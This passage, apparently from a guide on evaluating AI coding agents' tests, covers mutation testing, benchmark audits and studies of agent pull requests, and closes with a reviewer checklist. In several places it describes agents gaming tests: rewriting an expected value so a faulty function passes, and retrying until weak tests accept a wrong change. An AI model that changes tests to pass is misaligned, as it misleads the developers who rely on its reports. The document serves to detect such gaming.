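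| The function compares only the first letter. | `part[0:1] == 'I'` | No | "It rains." should give 0 and gives 1. |
| The comparison is reversed. | `part[0:2] != 'I '` | Yes | None needed, since "Hello world" gives 1. |

Testers call each faulty version a mutant, and a test "kills" a mutant if the test fails when run on it. This test kills one mutant out of four, so its mutation score is 25 percent despite full coverage. It misses the other three because none of its texts has a question mark, the only exclamation mark comes at the very end, and every sentence that starts with the letter I starts with the word "I".

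Adding the three extra texts as assertions raises the score to four out of four, but that score covers only the faults someone thought to plant. If `any` replaces `sum`, the function checks only whether a text contains a boredom, instead of counting them. All six assertions still pass, because none of the texts contains more than one boredom and Python treats `True` as equal to 1. A seventh assertion, with the text "I am bored. I am tired." and an expected value of 2, would catch this fault.

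*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) defines the mutation score of a test suite T as:

MS(T) = killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants)

The formula leaves out equivalent mutants, which give the same result as the original on every input. For example, one version of `is_bored` treats several marks in a row as a single mark. This only reduces the number of empty pieces of text, which never count as boredoms, so no test can detect the change. A person often has to identify these mutants, so mutation testing takes more work than measuring coverage.

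Under the same definition, a test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the current program's. The score therefore measures how well the tests detect changes to the current code, so a suite can score 100 percent on an incorrect program. For the input "Who did it? I.", a test that expects 0 could raise the score even though the function's description calls for 1.

### When the agent records a fault as correct

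Now give an agent the version of `is_bored` that ignores exclamation marks, and ask it for tests that pass. It reads the description and correctly expects 1 for "Hello! I am bored.", but the function returns 0 and the test fails. The agent can repair the function, or it can make this edit:

```python
assert is_bored("Hello! I am bored.") == 0   # was 1
```

The test now passes, but it records the faulty behaviour as correct. A later fix would look like a regression, and a developer or another agent might undo it.

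The agent in the original AutoDev run made the same kind of edit, and it was right because the description supported the new value. A reviewer who sees only the edit and the passing test can't tell the two cases apart, so a changed expected value needs a reason from outside the code, not just the fact that the function returns 0.

If the shop raises its free delivery limit to 60 euros, the expected fee for a 50-euro order should change from 0 to 5 euros, and the agent can cite the new terms in the pull request. If the agent can't find an outside reason to change the expected value, it should leave the test failing and report the conflict.

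New tests need the same check, although a copied output is harder to spot there, because the reviewer never sees an earlier, correct value.

Copying a program's current output into tests can be useful before a restructuring that should not change its behavior, because developers can then compare the output afterwards. The names of such tests should make their purpose clear, for example `test_output_before_restructuring`, so that nobody later mistakes the recorded values for requirements.

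### How many faults agents' tests catch

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed descriptions of 165 open-source programs, such as text processors and build tools. The agents had to write a complete test suite for each program without seeing its code. The researchers then ran each suite on an average of 74 mutants, which are altered versions of the program that each break one requirement in the description. Only tests that passed on the correct program counted. In a separate task, the same models wrote the programs from the descriptions.

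| Model | Mutants killed (percent) | Tests that pass on the correct program (percent) | Reference tests passed by the model's own program (percent) | Cost of one test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 96.1 | 91.8 | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9 | 88.2 | 86.2 | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7 | 94.4 | 86.9 | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6 | 78.1 | 66.8 | $0.14 |
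| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3 | 74.1 | 65.4 | $0.03 |

Nearly every test the best models wrote was valid, but their test suites missed about half of the faults. The models understood the descriptions well enough to write mostly correct programs, and letting them run the correct program while writing tests did not raise their scores. They therefore had more trouble choosing what to test than predicting the right result.

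Some suites were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80 percent fewer tests than the reference suites had. Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9 percent fewer and still missed 44.5 percent of the mutants, so the number of tests explains only part of the problem. The agents also left out important combinations of inputs. For example, one description required a `run` command to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignored the second path. Claude's test caught the fault because it used two paths, while GPT-5.6 Sol's test used one and missed it.

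Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from low to extra high increased its score from 31.3 to 46.5 percent and the cost per suite from $0.45 to $2.40.

These results don't show that people would do better. The reference suites kill every mutant because Egashira and colleagues kept only mutants that a reference test killed. In addition, a coding agent wrote those suites, basing them on each project's own tests and the program's observed behaviour.

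A direct comparison with people is more favourable to agents. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports these averages:

| Measure | Claude | Cursor | Codex | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage (percent) | 90.5 | 87.5 | 75.5 | 73.0 |
| Mutation score (percent) | 75.2 | 64.7 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Mutants killed per test | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.29 | 3.43 |
| Vacuous tests (percent) | 13.8 | 13.7 | 7.9 | 13.6 |

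The agents' average mutation score was 8.3 points higher than the human average, with a 95 percent interval of 2.9 to 13.7 points. Codex, which wrote far fewer tests than the other two agents, scored slightly below the human average. In every column, the mutation score is 15 to 23 points lower than coverage, so a reviewer who judges tests by coverage alone will overestimate both human and agent tests.

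The human tests killed many more mutants per test, although the estimate of the difference is imprecise. Developers may have to maintain a large suite in which each test contributes little. Vacuous tests, whose results don't change when a dummy replaces the code they should check, were about as common among the human tests as among those by Claude and Cursor.

An agent's tests may also repeat what other tests already check. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), the tests that agents added or edited on 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks killed 31 to 73 percent of the mutants, depending on the group of mutants. But only 4 to 9 percent of all mutants were killed by the agents' tests and missed by both the project's original tests and the benchmark's held-out tests. An ordinary project has no held-out tests, so an agent's tests would probably add more there.

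### Planting faults that matter

Conventional mutation tools change code by fixed rules, such as replacing `>` with `>=`. This takes little computation, but many of the resulting mutants don't resemble mistakes anyone would worry about. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), the time people spend reviewing the output of mutmut, a Python tool, often outweighs the savings in computation.

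*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes how Meta has used language models to make the faults more relevant. Engineers state a concern, a model plants faults related to it, and a model then writes tests that kill those mutants. For example, the owner of the online shop could say she is worried about paying a refund twice. A model might then remove the check for repeated requests and write a test that fails when the check is missing. Someone still has to confirm the expected result, because a test can kill the mutant and still treat a mistake in the current code as correct.

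It also helps to show the model the existing tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* reports that this led to subtler faults than leaving the tests out, even when only a few tests were available. The paper suggests having the model plant faults in the code changed by a pull request, so that developers can write stronger tests using the faults that the existing tests miss. If the model sees that none of the texts in the `is_bored` tests contains a question mark, an obvious fault to try is one that affects only texts with question marks.

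### What agents change in real projects

Pull requests show how agents test in everyday work, but not whether the tests catch faults. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,600 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31 percent in January 2025 to 52 percent in July.

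Part of that rise comes from a change in which agents people used. Devin made all the January pull requests, and even in July only 34 percent of its pull requests touched tests. By then Codex made about 69 percent of all the pull requests, and 58 percent of its pull requests touched tests. That was up from 31 percent in May, so there was also a real increase.

In 59 percent of Devin's pull requests that had test changes only in the initial version, at least one of those test files changed again before the pull request closed, compared with 4 percent for Codex. Haque and colleagues could not tell whether an agent or a person made these revisions. A low rate could mean either good tests or little review.

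The largest comparison with human work, by Milanese and colleagues, covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. They call 18,375 of these agent-supported because they found traces of an agent in them. Each repository had at least ten agent-supported pull requests and ten others, so the researchers could compare the two groups within the same project and adjust for the size of the change.

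With all projects pooled, test code changed in 60.1 percent of the agent-supported pull requests and 59.4 percent of the others. Within a typical project, however, the figures were 55.0 and 45.8 percent.

An invented example with two projects shows how pooling can even reverse a difference:

| Project | Human pull requests with tests | Agent pull requests with tests |
|---|---|---|
| A, where testing is common | 720 of 900 (80 percent) | 90 of 100 (90 percent) |
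| B, where testing is rare | 20 of 100 (20 percent) | 270 of 900 (30 percent) |
| Both together | 740 of 1,000 (74 percent) | 360 of 1,000 (36 percent) |

The agents test more in each project but appear to test far less overall because most of their work is in project B. Milanese and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. Agent-supported pull requests were concentrated in projects that test less, which hid the difference in how often they changed tests and reversed the difference in how much of a change was test code.

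Earlier, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, had pooled 9,704 pull requests in four languages and found similar rates of test changes, 42.9 percent with agents and 40.0 percent without. They also found that pull requests with agents more often added tests and less often modified or deleted them when the production code changed too. That pattern held up in the larger comparison within projects:

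| Type of test change | Odds ratio, agent-supported against human | Difference per 100 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a test | 1.50 to 1.58 | 7 to 10 more |
| Modifies a test | 0.70 to 0.76 | 5 to 8 fewer |
| Deletes a test | 0.51 to 0.77 | 1 to 4 fewer |

The odds are the number of pull requests that make a change divided by the number that don't. An odds ratio of 1.5 means 1.5 times the odds, which is less than 1.5 times as many pull requests. The ranges cover three situations: pull requests that change only tests, test changes linked to the new production code, and other test changes made alongside production code.

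The added tests looked much like the developers' own. They had similar numbers of assertions, and 6.4 percent of them lacked an explicit check, compared with 10.6 percent of the developers' tests. Part of that gap may exist because developers more often put checks in helper functions, and the researchers didn't count those checks.

Pull requests that modified existing tests rarely removed a test's last explicit check. This happened in 0.79 percent of the modified tests with agents and 0.49 percent without. The cases were concentrated in a few projects, and in some of these the removals were much more common with agents. The researchers didn't inspect the edits, some of which may only have moved a check into a helper function.

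These are observational data, so they can't show that agents caused the differences. Developers may give agents tasks that call for new tests and keep the awkward maintenance for themselves. Some of the "human" pull requests probably involved agents that left no trace. The study also includes only merged work, so reviewers may have corrected or rejected poor tests before the researchers could count them. The differences varied greatly between projects, so a team can check its own pull requests before assuming that the averages apply.

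### Whether the tests run the new code

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured whether tests run the lines that agents add. They studied 4,882 agent pull requests in Java and Python. Of those that changed production code, 50.4 percent changed no tests. For merged pull requests in projects they could build, they ran the test suite with and without the agent's test changes.

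| Merged pull requests | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Added lines that the existing tests run (percent) | 61.5 | 27.0 |
| Where the agent also changed tests: coverage of added lines without those changes (percent) | 70.5 | 24.8 |
| The same pull requests with the agent's test changes (percent) | 86.1 | 34.5 |
| Share of these pull requests in which coverage rose (percent) | 35.9 | 22.5 |

On average, the agents' tests increased coverage of the new lines, but in most pull requests they didn't. In Java, this was often because the existing tests already ran every new line. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests without an increase did add tests, but these ran other code.

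The low Python figures need careful reading because 58.4 percent of the import lines that agents added never ran during testing. Python runs a file's ordinary import lines when it loads the file, so the tests probably never loaded many of these files. Perhaps nobody had written tests for them, or part of the test suite didn't work in the researchers' environment.

Error-handling code had the weakest test coverage in both languages. Tests never ran 81.0 percent of the added lines in Python's error-handling blocks and 86.0 percent in Java's, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. In the refund task, this would be the code that runs when the payment service times out, and a fault there could refund a customer twice.

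Dipongkor and colleagues had no human pull requests to compare with. Milanese and colleagues did, and they found no clear difference in coverage between agent-supported and human work. When a pull request changed both tests and production code, the test suite ran 51.3 percent of the new production lines in agent-supported work and 48.1 percent in human work, so leaving new code untested is common in human work too. The data are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 3 percentage points for agents to an advantage of about 9.

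In pull requests that change only tests, however, the agents' tests ran 44.5 percent of the lines in the classes they touched, compared with 55.6 percent for human tests. This result is tentative because only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups.

### Tests that replace the real components

A test can run a new line and still avoid the part most likely to fail. In mocking, a test replaces a real component with a stand-in whose answers the test controls, like the fake payment service in the refund tests. Here is a poor use of it:

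```python
def test_refund():
    payments = Mock()
    payments.refund.return_value = "ok"
    assert refund_order(payments, order_id=7, euros=30) == "ok"
```

The stand-in accepts anything, so the test passes even if the function refunds 3,000 euros. Adding this line at the end would catch that mistake:

```python
    payments.refund.assert_called_once_with(order_id=7, cents=3000)
```

A test that uses a mock payment service checks what the function sent, but it will still pass if the function sends an amount in cents and the real service expects euros. Only a run with the payment provider's test account would reveal the mismatch.

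Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked for stand-ins in more than 1.2 million commits made in 2025 to Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of those by agents added a stand-in, compared with 26 percent of the others. The gap was smaller within projects. In those with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical shares were 27 and 24 percent, a negligible difference. In projects with more agent commits, they were 36 and 28 percent. Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in Java.

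So agents may use stand-ins somewhat more often, at least where they do a lot of the work. Hora and Robbes identified stand-ins mainly by names such as `mock` or `fake`, a method that measures how common stand-ins are but not whether they were appropriate. They recommend adding guidance on mocking to the project's agent instruction files. A useful rule for the shop would be to replace only outside services and use the disposable test database for everything else.

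### Old tests that still pass

A code change can also make existing tests inadequate without making them fail. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to jsoup, a Java library that reads and formats web pages. Developers corrected how the library places some elements on new lines. Several tests failed because they expected the old layout. Another test, `unwrap`, kept passing because it removed all line breaks before comparing results, so it couldn't detect the new layout or a mistake in it. The developers rewrote it to compare the formatted text and added a test for the corrected case.

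Shang and colleagues call a test like `unwrap` stale. They built a benchmark of 314 changes from 10 Java projects, gave each code change to an agent without the developers' test changes, and checked whether the agent found the tests that needed work. They tried seven combinations of agent and model, and the agents were Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode.

The agents had F1 scores of 45.7 to 49.4 percent overall, and about 36 percent on stale tests. F1 combines the share of affected tests that an agent found with the share of its choices that were right. The agents mostly ran the suite and repaired the tests that failed, which works for broken tests but can't reveal stale ones, which still pass.

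The benchmark uses the developers' own edits as the correct answers. Developers sometimes overlook a stale test or edit one that didn't need it, so some of the agents' choices that were marked wrong may have been reasonable. Still, the uniformly low scores suggest that changing the model won't solve the problem, and that someone has to explicitly ask agents to update stale tests.

Checking existing tests matters more if agents add tests and rarely revise old ones, as in the pull requests that Milanese and colleagues studied. A developer can ask the agent to list the existing tests that call each changed function and explain whether each would fail if the new behaviour were wrong. This won't find every affected test, since even a full analysis of direct code dependencies found only 66 percent of them in the benchmark.

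### A short inspection

For a typical pull request, a reviewer can check the agent's tests in this order:

1. **Look at the old assertions.** In a Python project with its tests in `tests/`, this command lists the assertion lines that the agent removed or rewrote:

   ```
   git diff main...HEAD -- tests/ | grep '^-.*assert'
   ```

A reviewer should find a reason outside the code for every test value the agent changed. If the agent deleted a whole test, the reviewer should check that the shop no longer needs the behaviour the test covered.

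2. **Work out a few expected values by hand.** Choose cases at a limit, such as an order of exactly 50 euros, and use the published terms without looking at the function.

3. **Plant three or four faults in the changed lines.** Do this in a separate copy of the project. Shift a limit, reverse a condition, and remove the handling of an error, one at a time. Run the agent's new tests after each change and then restore the code. For the delivery fix, changing `total >= 50` to `total > 50` should make the test at 50 euros fail, and changing it to `total >= 49` should make the test at 49.99 fail. If a fault survives, ask for a test that catches it, with an expected value from the shop's terms.

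4. **Check the stand-ins.** See whether the test checks what the code sends to each one, and whether another test uses the real component.

5. **Read the old tests that still pass.** Search the test folder for the name of each changed function. Look for tests that remove or ignore the part of the result that the change affects, as `unwrap` did.

If the agent has added a hundred tests, the reviewer can sample the new ones but should still read every assertion the agent removed or changed. There are usually far fewer of these, and each edit may have removed protection the project already had.

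## What a passing test suite shows about a change

Even a test suite that has passed this inspection can accept a wrong change or reject a correct one. How likely a passing change is to be correct depends on how often each error happens and on what share of the agent's changes are correct.

Suppose an agent delivers 100 changes, of which 60 are correct. Of the correct changes, 95 percent pass the tests, as do 30 percent of the incorrect ones.

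| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right changes | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong changes | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All changes | 69 | 31 | 100 |

So 69 changes pass, and 12 of those, or 17 percent, are wrong. The 69 percent pass rate also makes the agent look better than it is.

If p is the share of changes that are right, a the share of right changes that the tests accept, and b the share of wrong changes that they accept, then:

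share of passing changes that are wrong = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Passing the same tests is weaker evidence on harder work, where fewer of the agent's changes are right. If only 20 of the 100 changes are right, 19 right and 24 wrong changes pass, so more than half of the passing changes are wrong. If 90 are right, only about 3 percent of the passing changes are wrong. A team that has come to trust passing tests on small fixes should be more careful when it gives the agent difficult tasks, even if the tests are just as good.

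Stricter tests let fewer wrong changes through but reject more correct ones. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted about half of the correct changes and roughly 10 percent of the wrong ones. At those rates, if 60 of 100 changes are correct, 34 pass and only 4 of those are wrong, but 30 of the 66 that fail are correct.

### What repeated attempts do

An agent rarely stops at its first failure. Suppose it can't solve a task at all, and the tests accept 5 percent of its wrong attempts. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one false pass is:

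1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The chance of at least one false pass is 23 percent with 5 attempts and 92 percent with 50. Better tests reduce it a lot. If they accept only 1 percent of wrong attempts, the chance with 20 attempts is 18 percent.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so that each has a 5 percent chance whatever happened to the others. Real attempts often aren't. For example, the 5 percent could be an average over many tasks, where on one task in twenty the tests omit the case that matters and every wrong attempt passes, and on the rest no wrong attempt does. The chance that at least one wrong attempt passes would then still be 5 percent after 20 attempts. But an agent that reads the error messages can adjust each attempt to the tests, which can push the chance above 64 percent.

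Results cluster by task. In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) built a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 less common programming languages and ran Qwen 3.8 27B ten times on each task. The model passed on 43.8 percent of attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of passing, the model would have passed 99.7 percent of the tasks at least once. The actual figure was 73.3 percent, because the model kept passing on some tasks and failing on others.

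The number of attempts also affects a model's measured pass rate. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 81.5 percent of the time with one attempt. With three attempts, it passed at least once on 89.1 percent of the tasks, but all three times on only 73.8 percent. The first figure is the most relevant to someone who delegates a task once. When an agent reports success, its trajectory shows how many attempts it made, and a pass on the twentieth is more suspect than a pass on the first.

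### Wrong changes that pass

To find out what share of passing changes are wrong, someone has to judge those changes again by a better standard, because the share can't be calculated from the pass rate alone. Researchers have done this for SWE-bench, whose held-out tests come from each project's own developers. They wrote more tests and ran them on changes that agents had already submitted.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write the additional tests. They ran these on the human fix and the agents' changes, and two of the researchers examined each case where the results differed. One issue required making seaborn, a Python charting library, handle missing values when it fits a curve to two columns of data. The developers' test had missing values in both columns. One agent's change removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns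 then differed in length. It therefore passed the developers' test but failed when only one column had missing values.

The search found weak tests on 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and on 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, 170 of 599 passing changes (28.4 percent) were wrong in Lite, and 92 of 584 (15.7 percent) were wrong in Verified. These rates cover only tasks whose tests the researchers had already shown to be weak, so they don't apply to passing changes in general. Overall scores changed little, and the leading agent on Verified fell from 55.0 to 53.6 percent.

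Some of the errors came from the benchmark's scoring program rather than the tests. The program misread test logs, for example when one result ran over two lines. After Yu and colleagues corrected the program, the number of wrongly accepted changes on Verified rose from 92 to 169. A team's own continuous integration can fail in a similar way, such as by reporting success when a whole group of tests never ran.

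An overlapping team looked much harder. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for each Verified task in four steps:

1. A model writes extra tests based on the issue, the human fix and the existing tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program finds the code connected to the changed lines within the same function or class, and the model adds tests for any of these lines that no test runs.
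3. The model writes wrong variants of the human fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each variant concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently.
4. The model adds tests that reject the surviving wrong variants, and loosens tests that reject harmless ones.

The researchers applied the new tests to 11,041 passing changes from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent, and the rejections were spread across about half of the tasks. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place.

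The plain extra tests in the first step caused most of the rejections and alone lowered the agents' scores by an average of 10.3 points. Targeting lines that no test had run increased the drop to 11.3 points, and targeting the wrong variants increased it to 14.6.

Yu and colleagues also inspected 100 of the rejected changes by hand. They classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

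The 19.8 percent is probably somewhat too high. On 53 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the human fix, and the researchers had to correct them by hand. Without those tasks, the number of rejected changes falls to 1,683, or 15.2 percent. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. One issue was about changing how Django passes a database password to another program. The human fix also converts the password to text, and 25 changes that lacked this step failed a new test that used a non-text password. The issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords. A cautious developer would handle them, but it seems harsh to call the 25 changes wrong.

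### A repair that broke the next function

Another Django task, django-11276, leaves less room for argument. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its main example. Django's `escape` function replaces special characters with codes so that a web page can display them safely, and the issue requested a different format for those codes. But another function, `urlize`, has to convert those codes back into characters before it turns web addresses in a text into links. The human fix updated both functions, while an agent called Trae updated only `escape`.

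This sketch leaves out everything except the apostrophe:

```python
def escape(text):
    return text.replace("'", "&#x27;")     # the new code

def address_for_link(escaped):
    return escaped.replace("&#39;", "'")   # still expects the old code
```

The developers' test checked only the output of `escape`, roughly like this:

```python
assert escape("o'hara") == "o&#x27;hara"
```

Trae's change passes, because `escape` does exactly what the issue asked. A test that runs both functions one after the other exposes the mistake:

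```python
address = "example.com/o'hara"
assert address_for_link(escape(address)) == address
```

The second function doesn't recognise the new code and leaves it in the address, so the link is wrong. No test covered that path, and a reviewer who read only the lines that Trae had changed would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, she would have had to check which other code uses the output of `escape`.

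Li and colleagues found this gap without looking at any agent's work. Their system, Probe, creates altered versions of the human fix, called mutants, and checks which ones still pass every test. One mutant, which changed the part of the fix in `urlize`, passed them all. Probe then wrote a test that this mutant fails, and the test also caught Trae's mistake.

At least one mutant survived on 385 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 77 percent. That doesn't mean that agents had made such mistakes on 77 percent of the tasks, only that the tests would have let one through. In a sample of 77 tasks with surviving mutants, the researchers found four reasons:

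| Why the tests missed the fault | Share of the sample (percent) | Example from Django |
|---|---|---|
| They tried too few inputs. | 55.8 | The fix covers several security settings, and the test tries one. |
| They ran only some of the changed paths. | 19.5 | The test checks a customised function but not the default one. |
| Their assertions were too weak. | 16.9 | The test checks the contents of a page of results but not that it is a page object. |
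| They ran in an unrealistically clean environment. | 7.8 | A password is already set on the machine, which never happens in the test. |

Probe discards a new test if it fails on a harmless rewrite of the human-written fix, such as one with renamed variables. It produced 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. These tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points and rejected 329 of the changes that had passed before, or about 8.5 percent. Two of the researchers checked 66 of these rejections and found at most one doubtful case.

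Five agents appear in both the Probe and the SWE-ABS results, which also include reruns of UTBoost. The scores below are the percentages of Verified tasks each agent solved. The UTBoost column comes from Li and colleagues.

| Agent | Original tests | With UTBoost | With Probe | With SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trae, with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent, with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
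| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| EPAM, with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 61.8 |

The agents' changes are the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from the tests. All three methods lowered every score, but by very different amounts, and which of the five agents scores best depends on the method. The methods also find different mistakes. UTBoost rejected 129 changes by the ten agents and Probe rejected 329, but they had only 14 of these in common. Each method probably misses many errors, so a wrong-pass rate between 8 and 20 percent is a reasonable estimate for this benchmark, though the true rate could be lower or higher.

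Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. SWE-bench Pro is more difficult than Verified, with larger changes and four languages, but SWE-ABS lowered scores on a sample of 150 of its tasks by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

### Right changes that fail

Tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. According to OpenAI, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that at least 59.4 percent of these tasks had faulty tests that reject working solutions.

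Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE bench Verified benchmark is contaminated* reports that in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests relied on specific function names that the task never mentioned, and in 18.8 percent, they checked unrelated features. However, the article names a different model from the one OpenAI gives.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that a model had repeatedly failed. Faulty tests may cause such failures, so these tasks were more likely to have them than a random sample. Even if every other task is sound, the 59.4 percent found faulty amount to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

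Tests of this kind can favour a model that remembers the answer, because a model that solves the problem independently will fail if the test requires the developers' function name and the model picks another. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original human fixes, presumably because they had seen them in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. An independent audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. Some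 tests required the exact class names the developers had used.

Both audits suggest that a low score on this benchmark can't be blamed on the agent alone. But neither figure is the rate at which tests reject correct changes, because a broken task may reject some correct changes and accept others, and a vague description is a fault in the task rather than in its tests.

The best evidence of how much such faults lower an agent's score comes from Longtail-SWE, whose researchers scored the same changes before and after repairing the tests. Models attempted each task, other models judged whether the attempt or the task was at fault for each failure, and another agent repaired the tests or the description. For 63 tasks whose descriptions stayed the same, Dobrovolskii and colleagues ran the original and the repaired tests on three changes per task by Claude Opus 5.5.

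| Measure (percent of the 63 tasks, or of attempts for the first row) | Original tests | Repaired tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that pass | 29.1 | 67.2 |
| Tasks with at least one pass in three attempts | 36.5 | 77.8 |
| Tasks with three passes in three attempts | 20.6 | 54.0 |

The measured success rate more than doubled after the researchers changed the tests, with no edits to the agent's code. In one task, a program had to accept descriptions in a new text format as well as the old one. All three of Opus's changes did this, but they failed because the original tests also required the program to convert old descriptions to the new format, which nobody had asked for. All three passed after the researchers removed that requirement.

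The repairs made other tests stricter. Another task was to remove a certain kind of declaration throughout a project. One of Opus's changes left five in place, but the original tests passed because they checked only a few locations. The repaired tests checked many more and failed only on those five.

These tasks don't represent benchmarks in general. The researchers deliberately kept tasks with faulty tests if they could repair them, so the original tests were probably worse than average. Opus 5.5 also helped refine the final tests, along with other models, and the researchers consulted its stored attempts in the process, which may have made the tests more likely to accept its solutions. But the result also held for a weaker model, Qwen 3.8 27B. Its single-attempt success rate, measured over ten attempts per task, rose from 15.2 to 31.0 percent.

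People also find it hard to tell whether a test is faulty. For the same project, two engineers independently reviewed 65 tasks, with access to the code, the tests and an agent's attempt. They agreed on only 40, barely more than would be expected by chance. After comparing notes, they classed 51 of the 65 as defective. In most of the cases where they had disagreed, one of them had missed a defect. The three models used as judges flagged 49 of the 51 defective tasks, but also 7 of the 14 sound ones.

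The shop owner could cause the same problem with her own refund tests. If they call a function named `refund_order` and the task description doesn't mention that name, an agent that writes a correct function named `issue_refund` will fail all of them. She can avoid this by putting any name or format the tests rely on in the task description. If a change fails a test, it is worth asking whether the task required what the test checks before telling the agent to try again.

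### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers can reject a change that does everything the issue asked, for example because it duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. In a study published in March 2026, METR measured how often this happens by having four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 agent-written pull requests for 95 tasks.

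The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected. The maintainers didn't know whether a pull request came from a person or an agent. They decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes, and gave a main reason for each refusal.

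METR also slipped in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. Most of the rest were close, since the maintainers judged about 85 percent of the human fixes to be at least 80 percent of the way to mergeable. Maintainers evidently differ in taste, and their standards may have changed over the years. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50.

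After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automated tests did (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The reasons fell into three main groups:

- The code was poor, for example too long or not in the project's style.
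- The change solved the issue but broke other code.
- The change didn't solve the issue, although the tests had passed.

Only the last two count as wrong acceptances in the arithmetic above, so the 24 points don't measure how often the code was faulty. The mix of failures also differed between models. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 had considerably more trouble with code quality than the Claude models.

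METR also considered whether good changes had failed the tests. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid change had failed. OpenAI's 59.4 percent is much higher, but neither sample was random. OpenAI examined tasks that its model kept failing, while METR's 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check. A maintainer may also reject a change for its style even if the test it failed was wrong.

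The comparison puts the agents at an important disadvantage because each had a single attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas the human fixes had usually been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them. METR says it isn't claiming a limit on what agents can do, and it expects better prompts and feedback to remove many of the problems. Other conditions favoured the agents, since METR removed leftover debugging files from their changes and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a real project might have required.

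The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the size of the gap may be different today. METR found that acceptance by maintainers had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But this result is barely significant, and it largely disappears when the analysis includes only the leading model at each date.

The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Four reviewers are too few to show whether this reflects the projects or the reviewers. A team can easily check what a pass means in its own project by taking 20 or 30 agent changes that passed, mixing in some old human-written ones, hiding who wrote them, and counting how many its maintainers would merge.

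## When an agent satisfies the tests but not the task

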